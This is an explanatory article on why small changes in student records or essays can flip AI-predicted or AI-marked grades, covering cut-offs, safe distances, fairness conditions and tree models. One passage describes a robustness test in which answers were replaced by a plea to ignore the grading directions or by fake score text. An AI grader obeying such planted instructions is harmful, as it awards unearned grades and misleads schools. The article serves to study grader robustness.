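# How small changes in input alter AI predictions: the case of student grades

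## How AI systems grade students, and what counts as a small change

Schools, universities and testing agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict students' grades from facts such as earlier marks and absences, and to mark written work directly. In both uses, a slight change in the input, such as one more absence or a different word in an essay, can move the result from one grade to the next. Sometimes this is a fault, but it can also be correct, since a student who has learned slightly more may deserve the higher grade.

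### Predicting a grade from records

A record-based predictor is a model that predicts a student's grade from recorded facts. Its developer starts with the records of past students whose final grades are known. A learning program adjusts the model until its predictions are close to those grades. The school can then use the model on students who have not yet finished the course, for example to give early warning of failure. Nugraha, Supriadi and Setiadi (2026), in *Decision Tree-Based Early Warning System for Academic Failure*, compared three such models on 649 student records and chose a decision tree, a branching set of if-then rules, partly because people can read its rules.

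Many of these studies have used a public dataset called Student Performance, which comes from Cortez and Silva (2008), *Using data mining to predict secondary school student performance*. They gathered the data at two public secondary schools in the Alentejo region of Portugal during the 2005–2006 school year. The schools' paper records held little beyond marks and absences, so the researchers used questionnaires to ask students about such things as their parents' education, weekly study time and alcohol consumption. 788 students answered. The researchers dropped 111 answer sheets that lacked the details needed to match them to a school report, and ended up with 395 records for mathematics and 649 for Portuguese.

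Each record contains a student's marks for the first period (G1) and second period (G2) of the school year and the final mark (G3), all on the Portuguese scale from 0 to 20, where 10 is the pass mark. Absences range from 0 to 93. The task is to predict G3 from the rest. *Student Performance* (2014), the UCI Machine Learning Repository page that distributes the data, notes that G3 correlates strongly with G1 and G2, so predicting G3 without them is harder but much more useful. Schools rarely share data on minors, which is one reason *Investigating the Efficacy and Interpretability of ML Classifiers for Student Performance Prediction* (2026) still uses the same records.

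Rita, a fictional pupil, has a 10 for the first period, a 10 for the second, and 7 absences. She needs a final mark of 10 to pass. The simplest predictor that Cortez and Silva tried uses the second-period mark as the forecast of the final mark. None of their trained models beat it at predicting whether pupils would pass or fail mathematics. Rita's forecast is therefore 10, a pass. If a clerk had typed 9 for her second mark, the forecast would be a fail. Absences could also matter in a more elaborate model. One of the published decision trees separates pupils with fewer than 7 absences from pupils with 7 or more, but only among those with a first-period mark of 12 or 13.

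### Marking written work

Automated graders score students' written work, and many learn from essays that humans have already marked. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, built one around BERT, a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers. A pooling step condenses BERT's output into a single list, and a last layer turns that list into a score. Training adjusts the system to reduce the squared difference between its scores and the human ones. They also tested a design that stores a selection of marked answers for each grade and uses them to score new work. They used about 13,000 responses by high-school students to eight tasks. Some tasks were scored from 0 to 3 and one from 0 to 60, so a single point could be a third of the range or a sixtieth of it.

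A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions, so it can be told to grade work without being trained on scored answers. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to mark short science answers. Their prompt, the text given to the model, contained the question, a reference answer and a rubric stating what earns credit. The model compared the pupil's answer with these and returned a label such as "correct", "partially correct" or "irrelevant".

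Singla and colleagues reported in 2021 that states and language-testing agencies were already using automated graders on millions of candidates, and that public schools in Ohio used them without any human check. With LLMs, individual teachers can now automate grading too. In a survey by India's Central Square Foundation, 47% of the teachers who used generative AI used it to create assessments and grade them, according to Business Today's *48% better in practice, 17% lower in tests*. Universities are also looking for ways to reduce their markers' workload, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026).

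### From score to grade

Predictors and graders follow the same steps. A predictor takes the pupil's record as input, while a grader takes her answer and the grading instructions. The model then computes a numerical score. The grade depends on where that score falls relative to one or more cut-offs, which are the scores at which one grade ends and the next begins.

Testing specialists call the cut-off a cut score. In the National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary*, a score exactly on the cut belongs with the scores above it, so Rita's 10 is a pass. According to a glossary from the National Academies Press, a single cut score divides passing from failing, while two or more create three or more categories. Cortez and Silva tried both. Their pass/fail version has one cut-off, at 10. Their five-level version, which follows the conversion table of the Erasmus student exchange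 programme, has four, at 10, 12, 14 and 16. They also predicted the mark as a number, with no cut-off.

Some models show a grade but no score. A pass/fail classifier usually still computes a number internally, such as an estimated probability of passing, and applies a cut-off such as one half. With an LLM that returns only a label, a school can run the same answer several times and count the labels. Deng and colleagues ran each answer ten times and accepted a grade only when enough of the runs agreed. The share of agreeing runs can partly replace a score, because it roughly indicates how close the answer is to a grade boundary.

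A cut-off can turn a small change in a predicted mark into a different result. If Rita's predicted mark drops from 10.0 to 9.9, her pass becomes a fail although the model's output has hardly changed. If one extra absence lowers a predicted mark from 13 to 9, the pass also becomes a fail, but in this case the model's output has changed a lot in response to a small change in input.

### Terms for small changes

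The following terms describe what happens between a change and a grade. The numbers in the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Classroom example |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | A small change to an input, deliberate or accidental | A clerk enters 8 absences for Rita instead of 7. |
| Margin | The distance between a student's score and the nearest cut-off | Rita's predicted mark is 10.4 and the pass mark is 10, so her margin is 0.4. |
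| Flip | A change of grade that a perturbation causes | The eighth absence lowers the prediction to 9.8, and Rita's predicted pass becomes a fail. |
| Flip rate | The share of cases whose grade changes under a stated perturbation | A teacher adds one absence to each of 30 records and 3 predicted grades change, a flip rate of 10%. |
| Oversensitive | Giving a large change in score for a change that should matter little | Rita writes "big" in place of "large" and her essay loses a fifth of its marks. |
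| Overstable | Giving little or no change in score for a change that should matter | Rita adds "not" to her key sentence, which makes it false, and her score stays the same. |

A flip is a change in the grade, whereas oversensitivity and overstability concern the score. An oversensitive model might move a strong pupil's mark from 19 to 17 without a flip, since both marks fall in the top level. A model whose scores change only slightly will still flip the grade of a pupil who sits on the cut-off. The flip rate therefore depends on the students as well as the model. A class with many marks around 10 will produce more flips than a class of strong pupils, even if the model treats both classes alike.

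The terms "oversensitivity" and "overstability" come from research on reading comprehension. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) called an image classifier overly sensitive when invisible noise in a picture changes its output. They called a reading system overly stable when it fails to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. In their example, the system treats a statement that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 as equivalent to one that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. Singla and colleagues applied the terms to essays, but used overstability to mean that the score hardly changes after large changes in content. Both usages fit the definition in the table, which depends on whether the change should matter, not on how many words change.

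The same system can be too sensitive to some small changes and not sensitive enough to others, and correcting one fault may worsen the other. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes image classifiers that had become so insensitive to small changes that they missed some that altered the right answer for human viewers.

In student records, the natural unit of change is one step in one column, but steps in different columns are hard to compare. One mark is 5% of the Portuguese scale, one absence is about 1% of the recorded range, and a yes/no entry, such as whether the pupil wants to go on to higher education, cannot change by a small amount. In text, the number of altered words is a poor measure of the size of a change, as the "not" in Rita's sentence shows. Differences between human graders offer a rough yardstick for the resulting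 change in score. In a university computer-vision exam studied in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026), two human graders differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35. A shift of one mark is well below that average but can still change a grade.

### Which small changes should alter a grade

What counts as a small change depends on what the grade is supposed to measure, which testing specialists call the construct. *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the American Educational Research Association's testing standards, attributes to measurement error any variation in a test taker's scores that does not fit the construct's definition. Small changes in a grading system's input come from four main sources, and this rule applies to them differently.

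A recording error changes the data about a pupil but not the pupil herself, as when someone types 8 absences instead of 7 or a scanner misreads a handwritten word. Such an error should not change the grade. The model cannot guarantee this alone, because a record with a false eighth absence is identical to the record of a pupil who really has eight. Someone has to correct the record, and until then the best the model can do is change its predicted grade only slightly in response to the error.

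Harmless rewording changes the words of an answer but keeps its meaning. *perturber* (2026), which describes software that generates such changes, lists different vocabulary, a more formal or casual register, plainer language, and translation into another language and back. In a science test, none of these should alter the grade. In a language exam, vocabulary and register may be part of what is being graded, in which case the same rewording is a difference in achievement. Rewordings also need to be checked for harmlessness. When Deng and colleagues replaced words with synonyms automatically, some replacements changed the meaning or broke the grammar, and a lower mark for such an answer may be correct.

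A small but real difference in achievement should affect the score. Suppose Rita and a classmate solve the same physics problem, but only the classmate states the unit that the rubric asks for. The classmate should get a slightly higher score, and a higher grade too if the difference puts that score over a cut-off. A grader whose scores didn't depend on the unit would be overstable.

Deliberate manipulation is an attempt to get a grade that the student's work hasn't earned. Deng and colleagues tried replacing answers with either a plea to ignore the directions and grade the work as correct, or text that imitated the format of a score. A student could try something similar on a record-based predictor by choosing questionnaire answers that are likely to raise the predicted grade. These attempts should not raise a grade, and the school's rules on misconduct should determine whether they lower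 it.

A predictor forecasts a mark rather than measuring achievement, so its forecast may reasonably fall after a real eighth absence, which may be evidence that the final mark will be slightly lower. But facts that have no place in a grade can also be evidence. One rule that Cortez and Silva extracted predicts that a pupil with a first-period mark below 10 and a second-period mark of 9 will pass if the mother is a teacher or has a job classed as "other", and fail if she is at home or works in health care or civil services. That prediction might help a school decide whom to offer extra lessons, but it would not justify a lower grade, because the mother's job is not part of what the pupil has learned.

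### Random and worst-case changes

A random perturbation is a change that happens by chance, such as typing errors scattered over a year's records. A worst-case perturbation, also called adversarial, is the smallest change that alters the prediction. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) contrasts the two for classifiers in general. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, define the size of a worst-case perturbation as the shortest distance from a data point to the boundary where the classifier's output changes. For random noise, they measure the distance to that boundary in a randomly chosen direction, which is usually much longer when the input has many dimensions.

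Rita's record has about thirty entries besides her marks, but the decision trees that Cortez and Silva published use only two to five inputs each. A random error will therefore probably fall on an entry that does not affect the prediction, such as her travel time to school. Someone searching for the worst case would instead change her second-period mark.

The same contrast exists for text. Jia and Liang tested one procedure that added a randomly chosen distracting sentence to a passage, and another that tried several such sentences and kept whichever led to the worst answer. The second did more damage. A low flip rate under random changes therefore suggests that accidental changes will rarely alter a grade, but it is weak evidence about a student who can try twenty wordings before handing in the work. A pupil who has never heard of adversarial inputs may also reach a worst case by accident,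 if she happens to use the one word that lowers her grade.

### Changes outside the student's input

A grade can also change even if the student's record or answer stays the same. A teacher may rephrase the grading instructions, a supplier may replace the model with a newer version, or a school may retrain its predictor on another year's records. An LLM may even give a different mark if it grades the same text again, because it usually generates words partly at random.

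An extra word in Rita's answer affects only Rita, but these changes, such as an extra sentence in the instructions, affect everyone who sat the exam, and no student can find the cause in her own work. The effect can be large. Habibullah and colleagues found that a short preamble telling the model to be a strict grader raised the mean absolute error (the average size of the gap between a system's marks and the reference marks) to 8 or more on the 35-mark exam for 14 of 17 openly downloadable models.

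Whether such a shift is an error depends on what the school meant to change. The AERA chapter counts variation between qualified human raters as a source of error, and variation between two wordings of the same grading policy is much like it. If the two wordings lead to different marks for the same answer, the difference reveals nothing about the student. But if a new rubric rewards different things, the marks ought to change, and a grader that kept giving the old ones would be overstable with respect to its instructions.

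## What theory says about cut-offs and safe distances

A score can change by any amount, but a grade changes only in whole steps. There is therefore a cut-off between a clear fail and a clear pass where a tiny change in a pupil's record or answer alters the result. A better model can place the cut-off better but cannot remove it. A school can, however, calculate how far a pupil is from the cut-off and how likely a random error is to move her across it.

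### Why every grading rule jumps somewhere

Suppose a school predicts final marks with this invented formula:

score = 1.0 + 0.15 × first mark + 0.80 × second mark − 0.05 × absences

A score of 10 or more is a pass. Rita has two marks of 10 and has been absent 7 times, so she scores 1.0 + 1.5 + 8.0 − 0.35 = 10.15 and passes. The formula itself has no jumps, since halving any change in her record also halves the change in her score.

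Suppose Rita's first mark and absences stay fixed, while her second mark can take any value, including fractions. With a 5 she would score 6.15 and fail, and with a 15 she would score 14.15 and pass. The midpoint, 10, gives a pass, so the grade must change between 5 and 10. The midpoint of that range, 7.5, gives 8.15, a fail, so the change lies between 7.5 and 10. Each further halving leaves a smaller range with a fail at the bottom and a pass at the top, and the ranges close in on 9.8125. Two pupils on either side of that value can be almost identical and still get different grades.

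This argument relies only on the fact that some records pass and others fail, so it applies to any model. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a general proof that a classifier whose inputs fill a region without gaps can be continuous (free of jumps) only if it puts every input in the same class. Without jumps, every record would be surrounded by records with the same grade. But if a gapless region contains two grades, they must meet somewhere, and a record at the meeting point has neighbours with the other grade.

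Real marks are whole numbers, so the halving stops at two neighbouring values. For Rita these are 10, which gives a pass, and 9, which gives 9.35 and a fail. Text also changes in steps. If someone edits a failing answer into a passing one, one character at a time, at least one of those edits must change the grade from a fail to a pass.

A jump does little harm if no pupils are near it. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) shows that if a gap separates the classes, a classifier can be both accurate and robust, because it can switch from one class to the other inside the gap. The paper found such gaps in four image datasets. Pupils' marks are unlikely to have one, because 9 and 10 are adjacent on the Portuguese scale and an ordinary class probably contains pupils with each.

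Adding a third outcome for doubtful cases doesn't help either. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) discusses a related problem, named after a donkey that starves because it can't choose between two equally distant bales of hay. Lamport argued that a physical mechanism cannot always make a discrete choice from a continuous input within a fixed time. Adding a special action for cases where the decision-maker can't decide, he wrote, "merely pushes the decision back one level". If the school sends scores from 9.8 to 10.2 to a teacher, there are two cut-offs, and a tiny change in a score near either one can decide whether the teacher sees it. Extra grade bands also add cut-offs.

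### The Lipschitz constant and the safe distance

How much a pupil's record can change before her grade does depends on two things: her margin and the steepness of the score. Mathematicians measure steepness with the Lipschitz constant, L, which is the most a score can move per unit of input. Write s(x) for the score of record x, and d(x, y) for the distance between records x and y. L is the smallest number for which

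|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

holds for every pair of records.

To change the grade, a perturbation must move the score by at least the margin, m. A perturbation of size d can move the score by at most L × d, so d must be at least m / L for the grade to change. The safe distance is therefore m / L, and any smaller change leaves the grade as it was.

Rita's margin is 0.15. If only one entry in her record changes, L is the number by which the formula multiplies that entry, ignoring the sign.

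| Entry | L | Safe distance (0.15 / L) | Effect on Rita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absences | 0.05 | 3 absences | Three more give 10.00, a pass. Four more give 9.95, a fail. |
| First mark | 0.15 | 1 mark | One mark less gives 10.00, a pass. Two less give 9.85, a fail. |
| Second mark | 0.80 | 0.19 marks | One mark less gives 9.35, a fail. |

If several entries can change at once, the school needs one distance for the whole record. It could add up the changes, counting one absence the same as one mark. L is then 0.80, the largest multiplier, and the safe distance is 0.19. This guarantee is correct but very cautious. It doesn't cover even one extra absence, although Rita could have three without crossing the cut-off, because the whole change could fall on her second mark. The result also depends on the units. If the school counted absences in weeks of five days, the multiplier for absences would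 be 0.25 instead of 0.05.

The same reasoning works for a model that computes a separate score for each grade and picks the highest. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) divides the gap between the winning score and each rival by that gap's Lipschitz constant, and uses the smallest result as the safe distance. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still calls a bound of this kind the standard robustness certificate, meaning a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the output. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) contrasts such proofs with adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs. This may make the model more robust, but it doesn't provide a formal guarantee.

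A single L for all inputs can make the guarantee too weak to be useful. If a predictor's score falls by 0.05 per absence, but by 4 points between the sixth and seventh, its overall L is 4 per absence. A pupil with 20 absences and a margin of 1 would then have a safe distance of a quarter of an absence, even though the steep drop is far from her record. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) therefore uses a local constant, which covers only the inputs near the one in question. From 7 absences upwards, the local constant is 0.05. Her margin would allow a change of 20 absences at that rate, but the constant holds only down to 7 absences, so her safe distance is 13. In some models, such as decision trees, the score itself jumps suddenly, and no finite L exists across a jump.

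L is also uninformative without the margin. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about classifiers in general. If the school multiplies every number in Rita's formula by ten and sets the pass mark at 100, L rises from 0.8 to 8, but no pupil's grade changes. Rita's margin also grows tenfold, so her safe distance stays at 0.19. A supplier who advertises a low L has therefore said little about how often grades will flip.

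Even finding L is a problem for LLMs. Von Berg and colleagues note that self-attention, the part of an LLM that relates the words of a text to one another, is in general not Lipschitz continuous, so there may be no finite L that covers every possible essay. Even if one exists, the school would need a better measure of the distance between two texts than the number of altered words.

### Random error and the chance of a flip

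The safe distance protects against the worst possible change, but most errors in school data are accidents, and for these the school needs to know how likely a flip is. Suppose Rita knows enough to earn 10 on the second test, but her actual mark varies by chance, for instance with the choice of questions. Suppose also that the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that the standard error, the typical size of this variation, is 1 mark. The formula multiplies the second mark by 0.80, so the standard error of the score is 0.8.

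Rita fails if the error lowers her score by more than 0.15, which is 0.19 standard errors. The chance of this is about 43%. Her classmate Tiago has two marks of 12 and 5 absences, and scores 12.15. He fails only if the error lowers his score by more than 2.15, or 2.69 standard errors, and the chance of that is about 0.4%. In general, with a single cut-off,

chance of a flip = Φ(−margin / standard error of the score)

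where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| Score without error | Margin | Margin in standard errors | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.15 (Rita) | 0.15 | 0.19 | 43% |
| 10.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 16% |
| 11.60 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.3% |
| 12.15 (Tiago) | 2.15 | 2.69 | 0.4% |

These figures treat the second mark as a continuous quantity. If the teacher rounds it to a whole number, Rita fails only when she loses at least one full mark, and her chance of a flip drops to about 31%. Tiago fails when he loses three marks or more, so his chance rises to about 0.6%, still far below hers.

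If the school made the test more reliable by halving the standard error to half a mark, Rita's chance of a flip would fall only from 43% to 35%, while Tiago's would fall almost to zero. For a pupil exactly on the cut-off, the chance stays at 50% however small the standard error is, because the error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Better measurement narrows the range of scores in which pupils are at risk, but those closest to the cut-off still face some risk.

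An average flip rate hides these differences. In a class of 30 with 3 pupils like Rita and 27 like Tiago, the expected flip rate is about 4.6%, but the three have a nearly even chance of a flip and the rest have almost none. A class in which all 30 pupils score 11.35 has the same expected rate, and every pupil in it has that same risk. A school that saw only the average could not tell the two classes apart and wouldn't know whose grades to check. The number of cut-offs matters too. If the scale had another cut-off at 12, Tiago would be as close to a boundary as Rita is.

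Averages of the safe distance have the same weakness, because a good average for a whole school does not show how large Rita's own safe distance is. They are still useful for comparing models. Von Berg and colleagues measure a classifier's stability by the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different class. In their experiments on two image datasets, wider neural networks were more stable by this measure, and stability rose along with accuracy on new images. They also prove, under certain assumptions about the data, that a model which fits its training examples almost perfectly with only about as many parameters as examples must be unstable, so a near-perfect fit to past records does not prove that a model is stable.

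### Treating similar pupils similarly

The jump also raises a question of fairness. Inês has the same marks as Rita but 11 absences instead of 7, so she scores 9.95 and fails. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose that any two people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. They express this as a Lipschitz condition. Their classifier gives each person a probability of each outcome, and the outcome probabilities of two people may differ by no more than the distance between those people. With only two outcomes, pass and fail, the condition becomes

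|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

where p(x) is the probability that pupil x passes, and d runs from 0 for pupils who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for pupils who are entirely different.

Suppose the school agrees that each absence counts for 0.025, so the distance between Rita and Inês is 0.10. Under the hard cut-off, Rita passes with probability 1 and Inês with probability 0. The difference of 1 is ten times the 0.10 that the condition allows.

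Loosening the condition doesn't solve the problem with a cut-off. In *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) allow the difference in treatment to be as large as α × d + β, where d is the distance between two people and α and β are constants that the school could choose. They prove that if records can be arbitrarily close together, a single fixed rule that passes some people and fails others breaks this condition for every α, unless β is at least 1. This is because the distance between two people on either side of the cut-off can shrink towards zero while the difference in their treatment stays at 1. But when β is 1, the condition permits any treatment at all. Records in whole numbers can't get arbitrarily close, so a cut-off would meet the condition if α were large enough, but an α that large would let a single absence justify the difference between a pass and a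 fail.

Random assignment can satisfy the condition because a probability, unlike a grade, can change gradually. The school could let the chance of passing rise in a straight line from 0 at a score of 9 to 1 at a score of 11. Rita would then have a 57.5% chance of passing and Inês a 47.5% chance. The difference, 0.10, equals the distance between the two students.

If the school drew lots separately for each pupil, Rita and Inês would get different results about half the time, and in about a fifth of cases Inês would pass while Rita failed. Wu and colleagues show that a single random cut-off for everyone avoids this. The school would pick one pass mark at random between 9 and 11 for the whole class. Rita and Inês would get different results only if that mark fell between their scores, which would happen 10% of the time, and Inês could never pass while Rita failed. However, with a shared cut-off,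 the number of pupils who pass can vary more from one draw to the next.

This kind of fairness exists only before the draw. Once the school has picked a pass mark of, say, 10.1, it has a hard cut-off again, and two pupils just on either side of it have the same complaint as before. Wu and colleagues also mention the problem that any random classifier may give the same person different results on different attempts. If the school allowed resubmissions with a new draw each time, a persistent pupil could submit unchanged work until it passed.

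Dwork and colleagues point out that a rule giving everyone the same probabilities always meets the condition. A school could pass every pupil with probability 70%, whatever they had learned, but nobody would want such a rule. Dwork and colleagues therefore also assign a loss to each outcome, such as passing a pupil who should fail, and choose the rule with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the condition.

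An unreliable test can also meet the condition by accident. With the test error from the earlier example and a hard cut-off at 10, a pupil with an error-free score of 10.15 has about a 57% chance of passing, and a pupil with 9.95 has about a 48% chance. These chances are almost the same as in the lottery, so if the school measures the distance between pupils by their error-free scores, the test meets the condition about as well as the lottery does. The condition limits how much the chances of similar pupils may differ, but it doesn't require the randomness to be deliberate or pupils to know about it.

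### Who decides which pupils are similar

The most serious objection to this principle is that someone must first define similarity. In the example, the school decided that one absence counts for 0.025. If it had decided that absences are no evidence of what a pupil has learned, the distance between Rita and Inês would be 0, and any difference in their chances of passing would be unfair. If it regarded attendance as part of the course, four absences might count for much more than 0.10. The same formula and lottery could be fair under one definition and unfair under another.

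Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying the distance is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They propose making it public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. When the true distance is unknown, they would accept society's best available approximation. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) objects that defining an agreed distance would seem to require solving a difficult fairness problem first. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) questions whether there is one right answer to approximate, because people disagree about what makes two individuals similar, and even a single view is hard to turn into a measurement.

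*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) goes further and calls the principle of consistency empty until a substantive idea of fairness determines which cases are alike. On this view, the Lipschitz condition only helps people apply an idea of fairness they already have. The objection is correct that the moral judgement lies in deciding which cases are alike, but the condition is still useful to a school that has made part of that judgement.

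One way to build a distance is to ask people about particular cases. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes a method that approximates a distance from a limited number of judgements by a "human fairness arbiter", a qualified and fair-minded person who decides which people are similar. In a school, this could be an experienced teacher who compares pairs of pupils. Another teacher might compare the same pairs differently, and the method doesn't settle that disagreement, though it does make the judgement explicit.

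The school can run some checks without defining the distance between every pair of records. Teachers who disagree about absences may still agree that a mother's job should make no difference to a grade. Two records that differ only in the mother's job are then at distance 0, so any difference in their grades breaks the condition.

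## How different models turn a small change into a jump

One more absence may lower Rita's predicted mark slightly or by almost two marks, depending on the type of model the school uses. The table shows invented predictions for Rita from four types of model as her absences rise and the rest of her record stays the same. The pass mark is 10.

| Model | 6 absences | 7 absences | 8 absences | 9 absences | 28 absences |
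|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 10.20 | 10.15 | 10.10 | 10.05 | 9.10 |
| Decision tree | 10.80 | 10.80 | 8.90 | 8.90 | 8.90 |
| Random forest | 10.23 | 10.08 | 9.89 | 9.72 | 8.90 |
| Neural network | 10.70 | 10.60 | 9.10 | 9.08 | 8.70 |

With her actual 7 absences, Rita passes under all four models. With an eighth, she still passes under the linear model but fails under the other three.

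### Linear and logistic models

The linear predictions come from the formula in the previous section, which subtracts 0.05 marks per absence. The first absence lowers the prediction by as much as the twenty-eighth, and the only jump is at the cut-off.

A logistic model predicts the probability of passing. It computes a weighted sum, as a linear model does, and converts it to a probability with an S-shaped curve. Suppose the school applied such a curve to the linear score:

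probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × (score − 10)))

The probability changes without jumps. Rita's score of 10.15 gives a probability of 57.4%, and an eighth absence lowers it to 55.0%. For her classmate Tiago, who scores 12.15, one more absence lowers it only from 98.7% to 98.5%. The curve is steepest at 50%, which is also the usual cut-off, but even there one more absence lowers the probability by at most 2.5 percentage points.

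A developer can still create a jump through how she enters the data. If she replaces the number of absences with a yes/no entry for "more than 7 absences", the eighth absence changes the score by the full weight of that entry, and later absences have no further effect.

### Decision trees

A decision tree sends each record through a series of comparisons until it reaches a leaf, an end point that holds one predicted mark. The tree in the table makes only one comparison, predicting 10.8 for pupils with up to 7.5 absences and 8.9 for all others. The eighth absence therefore lowers the predicted mark by 1.9, and the next twenty don't change it. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the documentation of a widely used Python library, describes such predictions as "neither smooth nor continuous".

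The same tree can therefore be oversensitive at one point and overstable elsewhere. An eighth absence outweighs Rita's margin of 0.8, while a pupil with 8 absences and one with 28 get the same prediction. But a sudden drop can be correct. If the school barred pupils with more than 7 absences from the final exam, the eighth absence would matter far more than the seventh, and a linear model would miss this.

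The learning program chooses the split from the records of past pupils. Suppose there are twenty of them, in four groups of five:

- The five with 3 absences averaged 11.0.
- The five with 7 absences averaged 10.6.
- The five with 8 absences averaged 9.0.
- The five with 12 absences averaged 8.8.

The program tries the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring values. For each midpoint, it uses the average mark on each side as the prediction for that side and adds up the squared errors. It then picks the midpoint with the smallest total.

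| Candidate split | Average mark below | Average mark above | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 absences | 11.0 | 9.5 | 8.82 |
| 7.5 absences | 10.8 | 8.9 | 18.05 |
| 10 absences | 10.2 | 8.8 | 7.35 |

The program chooses the split at 7.5. If there were more than one input, it would also try every midpoint of every other input. After each split, the program repeats the search on each side until a stopping rule applies, such as a minimum number of pupils in a group. In scikit-learn's terms, this search is greedy because the program picks the best split at each stage without checking whether another choice would lead to a better tree overall.

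### Why the split point is partly arbitrary

Any split between 7 and 8 absences would separate the twenty pupils in the same way, so the data give no reason to prefer one. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) describes the midpoint as a compromise between equivalent thresholds. The convention also appears in *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5*, which is about an older tree-learning program.

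Thresholds that are equivalent for past pupils may not be equivalent for new ones, as *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) points out. If no past pupil had between 8 and 11 absences, a threshold midway between 7 and 12 would fall at 9.5. A new pupil with 9 absences would then get a higher prediction than one with 10, although the school has no data on past pupils with either number of absences.

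When inputs are whole numbers, a midpoint can also fall exactly on a value that a pupil may have. If the past pupils had 7 or 9 absences but never 8, the split would be at 8. The prediction for a new pupil with 8 absences would then depend on whether the software sends values equal to the threshold to the lower or the upper side. Timár and Kovács (2023) note in *The Conditioning Bias in Binary Decision Trees and Random Forests* that scikit-learn sends them to the lower side, while the tree package for the programming language R sends them to the upper side. With the same tree, the pupil would get 10.8 from one program and 8.9 from the other.

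Timár and Kovács measured how much this choice matters on 40 datasets, half for predicting categories and half for predicting numbers. Each had at least one input with evenly spaced values, such as marks or absences. In random forests that predicted numbers, up to 38% of the thresholds fell on a value in the data. Switching between the two rules made a statistically significant difference to overall accuracy in most datasets, but in only about 30% for single trees that predicted categories.

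The differences in accuracy were small. The largest, 2 percentage points of r² (the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains), was in a dataset with only 23 records. But r² is calculated over all cases, including those the rule doesn't affect, while the prediction for the pupil with 8 absences would differ by the full 1.9 marks.

Testing both rules and keeping the better one is unreliable, because the thresholds may move when the developer retrains the model on all the data. Timár and Kovács propose averaging the predictions from both rules. The pupil with 8 absences would then get 9.85, so one drop of 1.9 becomes two of 0.95. In their tests, averaging was never significantly worse than both rules. It only affects pupils exactly on a threshold, whereas the soft splits described in a later section spread the change over a wider range.

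The split can also move when the school retrains the tree on another year's pupils. In *Improving Random Forests by Smoothing*, Liu, Luong and colleagues (2025) analysed a simple case in which the outcome itself changes at one point and past cases are spread evenly on both sides. They proved that with many cases, the typical error in the split is the distance covered on each side divided by the number of cases. With 100 pupils spread over 10 absences on each side, the typical error would be 0.1 absences, and with 20 pupils it would be about 0.5. Real marks also vary for reasons other than absences, so the error would probably be larger. Splits deep in a tree are especially uncertain because few pupils reach them.

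### Random forests and boosted trees

A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. The learning program trains each tree on a different random sample of the past pupils, so the trees place their splits differently. In the forest in the table, each of 100 trees drops from 10.8 to 8.9 at some number of absences, and 10 of them do so between 7 and 8. The eighth absence therefore costs

10 × 1.9 / 100 = 0.19 marks.

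The single large drop is now split into several smaller ones. Rita still fails, because her prediction falls from 10.08 to 9.89, but a pupil with the same absences who started 0.5 above the pass mark would now pass.

*Two-stage Best-scored Random Forest for Large-scale Regression* (2019) argues that adding trees gradually smooths out the jumps, since a point on the boundary of one tree is unlikely to be on the boundaries of many others. This holds less well for school records, because every tree with a split anywhere between 7 and 8 absences lowers the score at the eighth absence. If the past data show a strong drop there, 60 of the 100 trees might split there, and the eighth absence would lower the score by 1.14 marks. A forest of 1,000 trees would have about 600 such splits and nearly the same drop. Small datasets tend to produce trees with fewer, larger groups of pupils, which leads to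 larger jumps, according to Liu and colleagues.

Boosting builds the trees one after another. Each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and the model sums their outputs. Developers usually scale down each tree's contribution, which keeps the individual steps small. But several trees can split in the same place, and their steps then add up. *Gradient boosting machine with partially randomized decision trees* (2020) describes how a later tree can repeat or enlarge a jump between two training points.

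In both forests and boosted trees, the thresholds of all the trees together divide the space of possible records into regions, and the score is constant within each region (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*). If the trees use three thresholds for absences and four for the second mark, there are 4 × 5 = 20 regions. A small change in a pupil's record changes the score only if it moves the record into another region, and the size of the jump depends on which boundary the record crosses.

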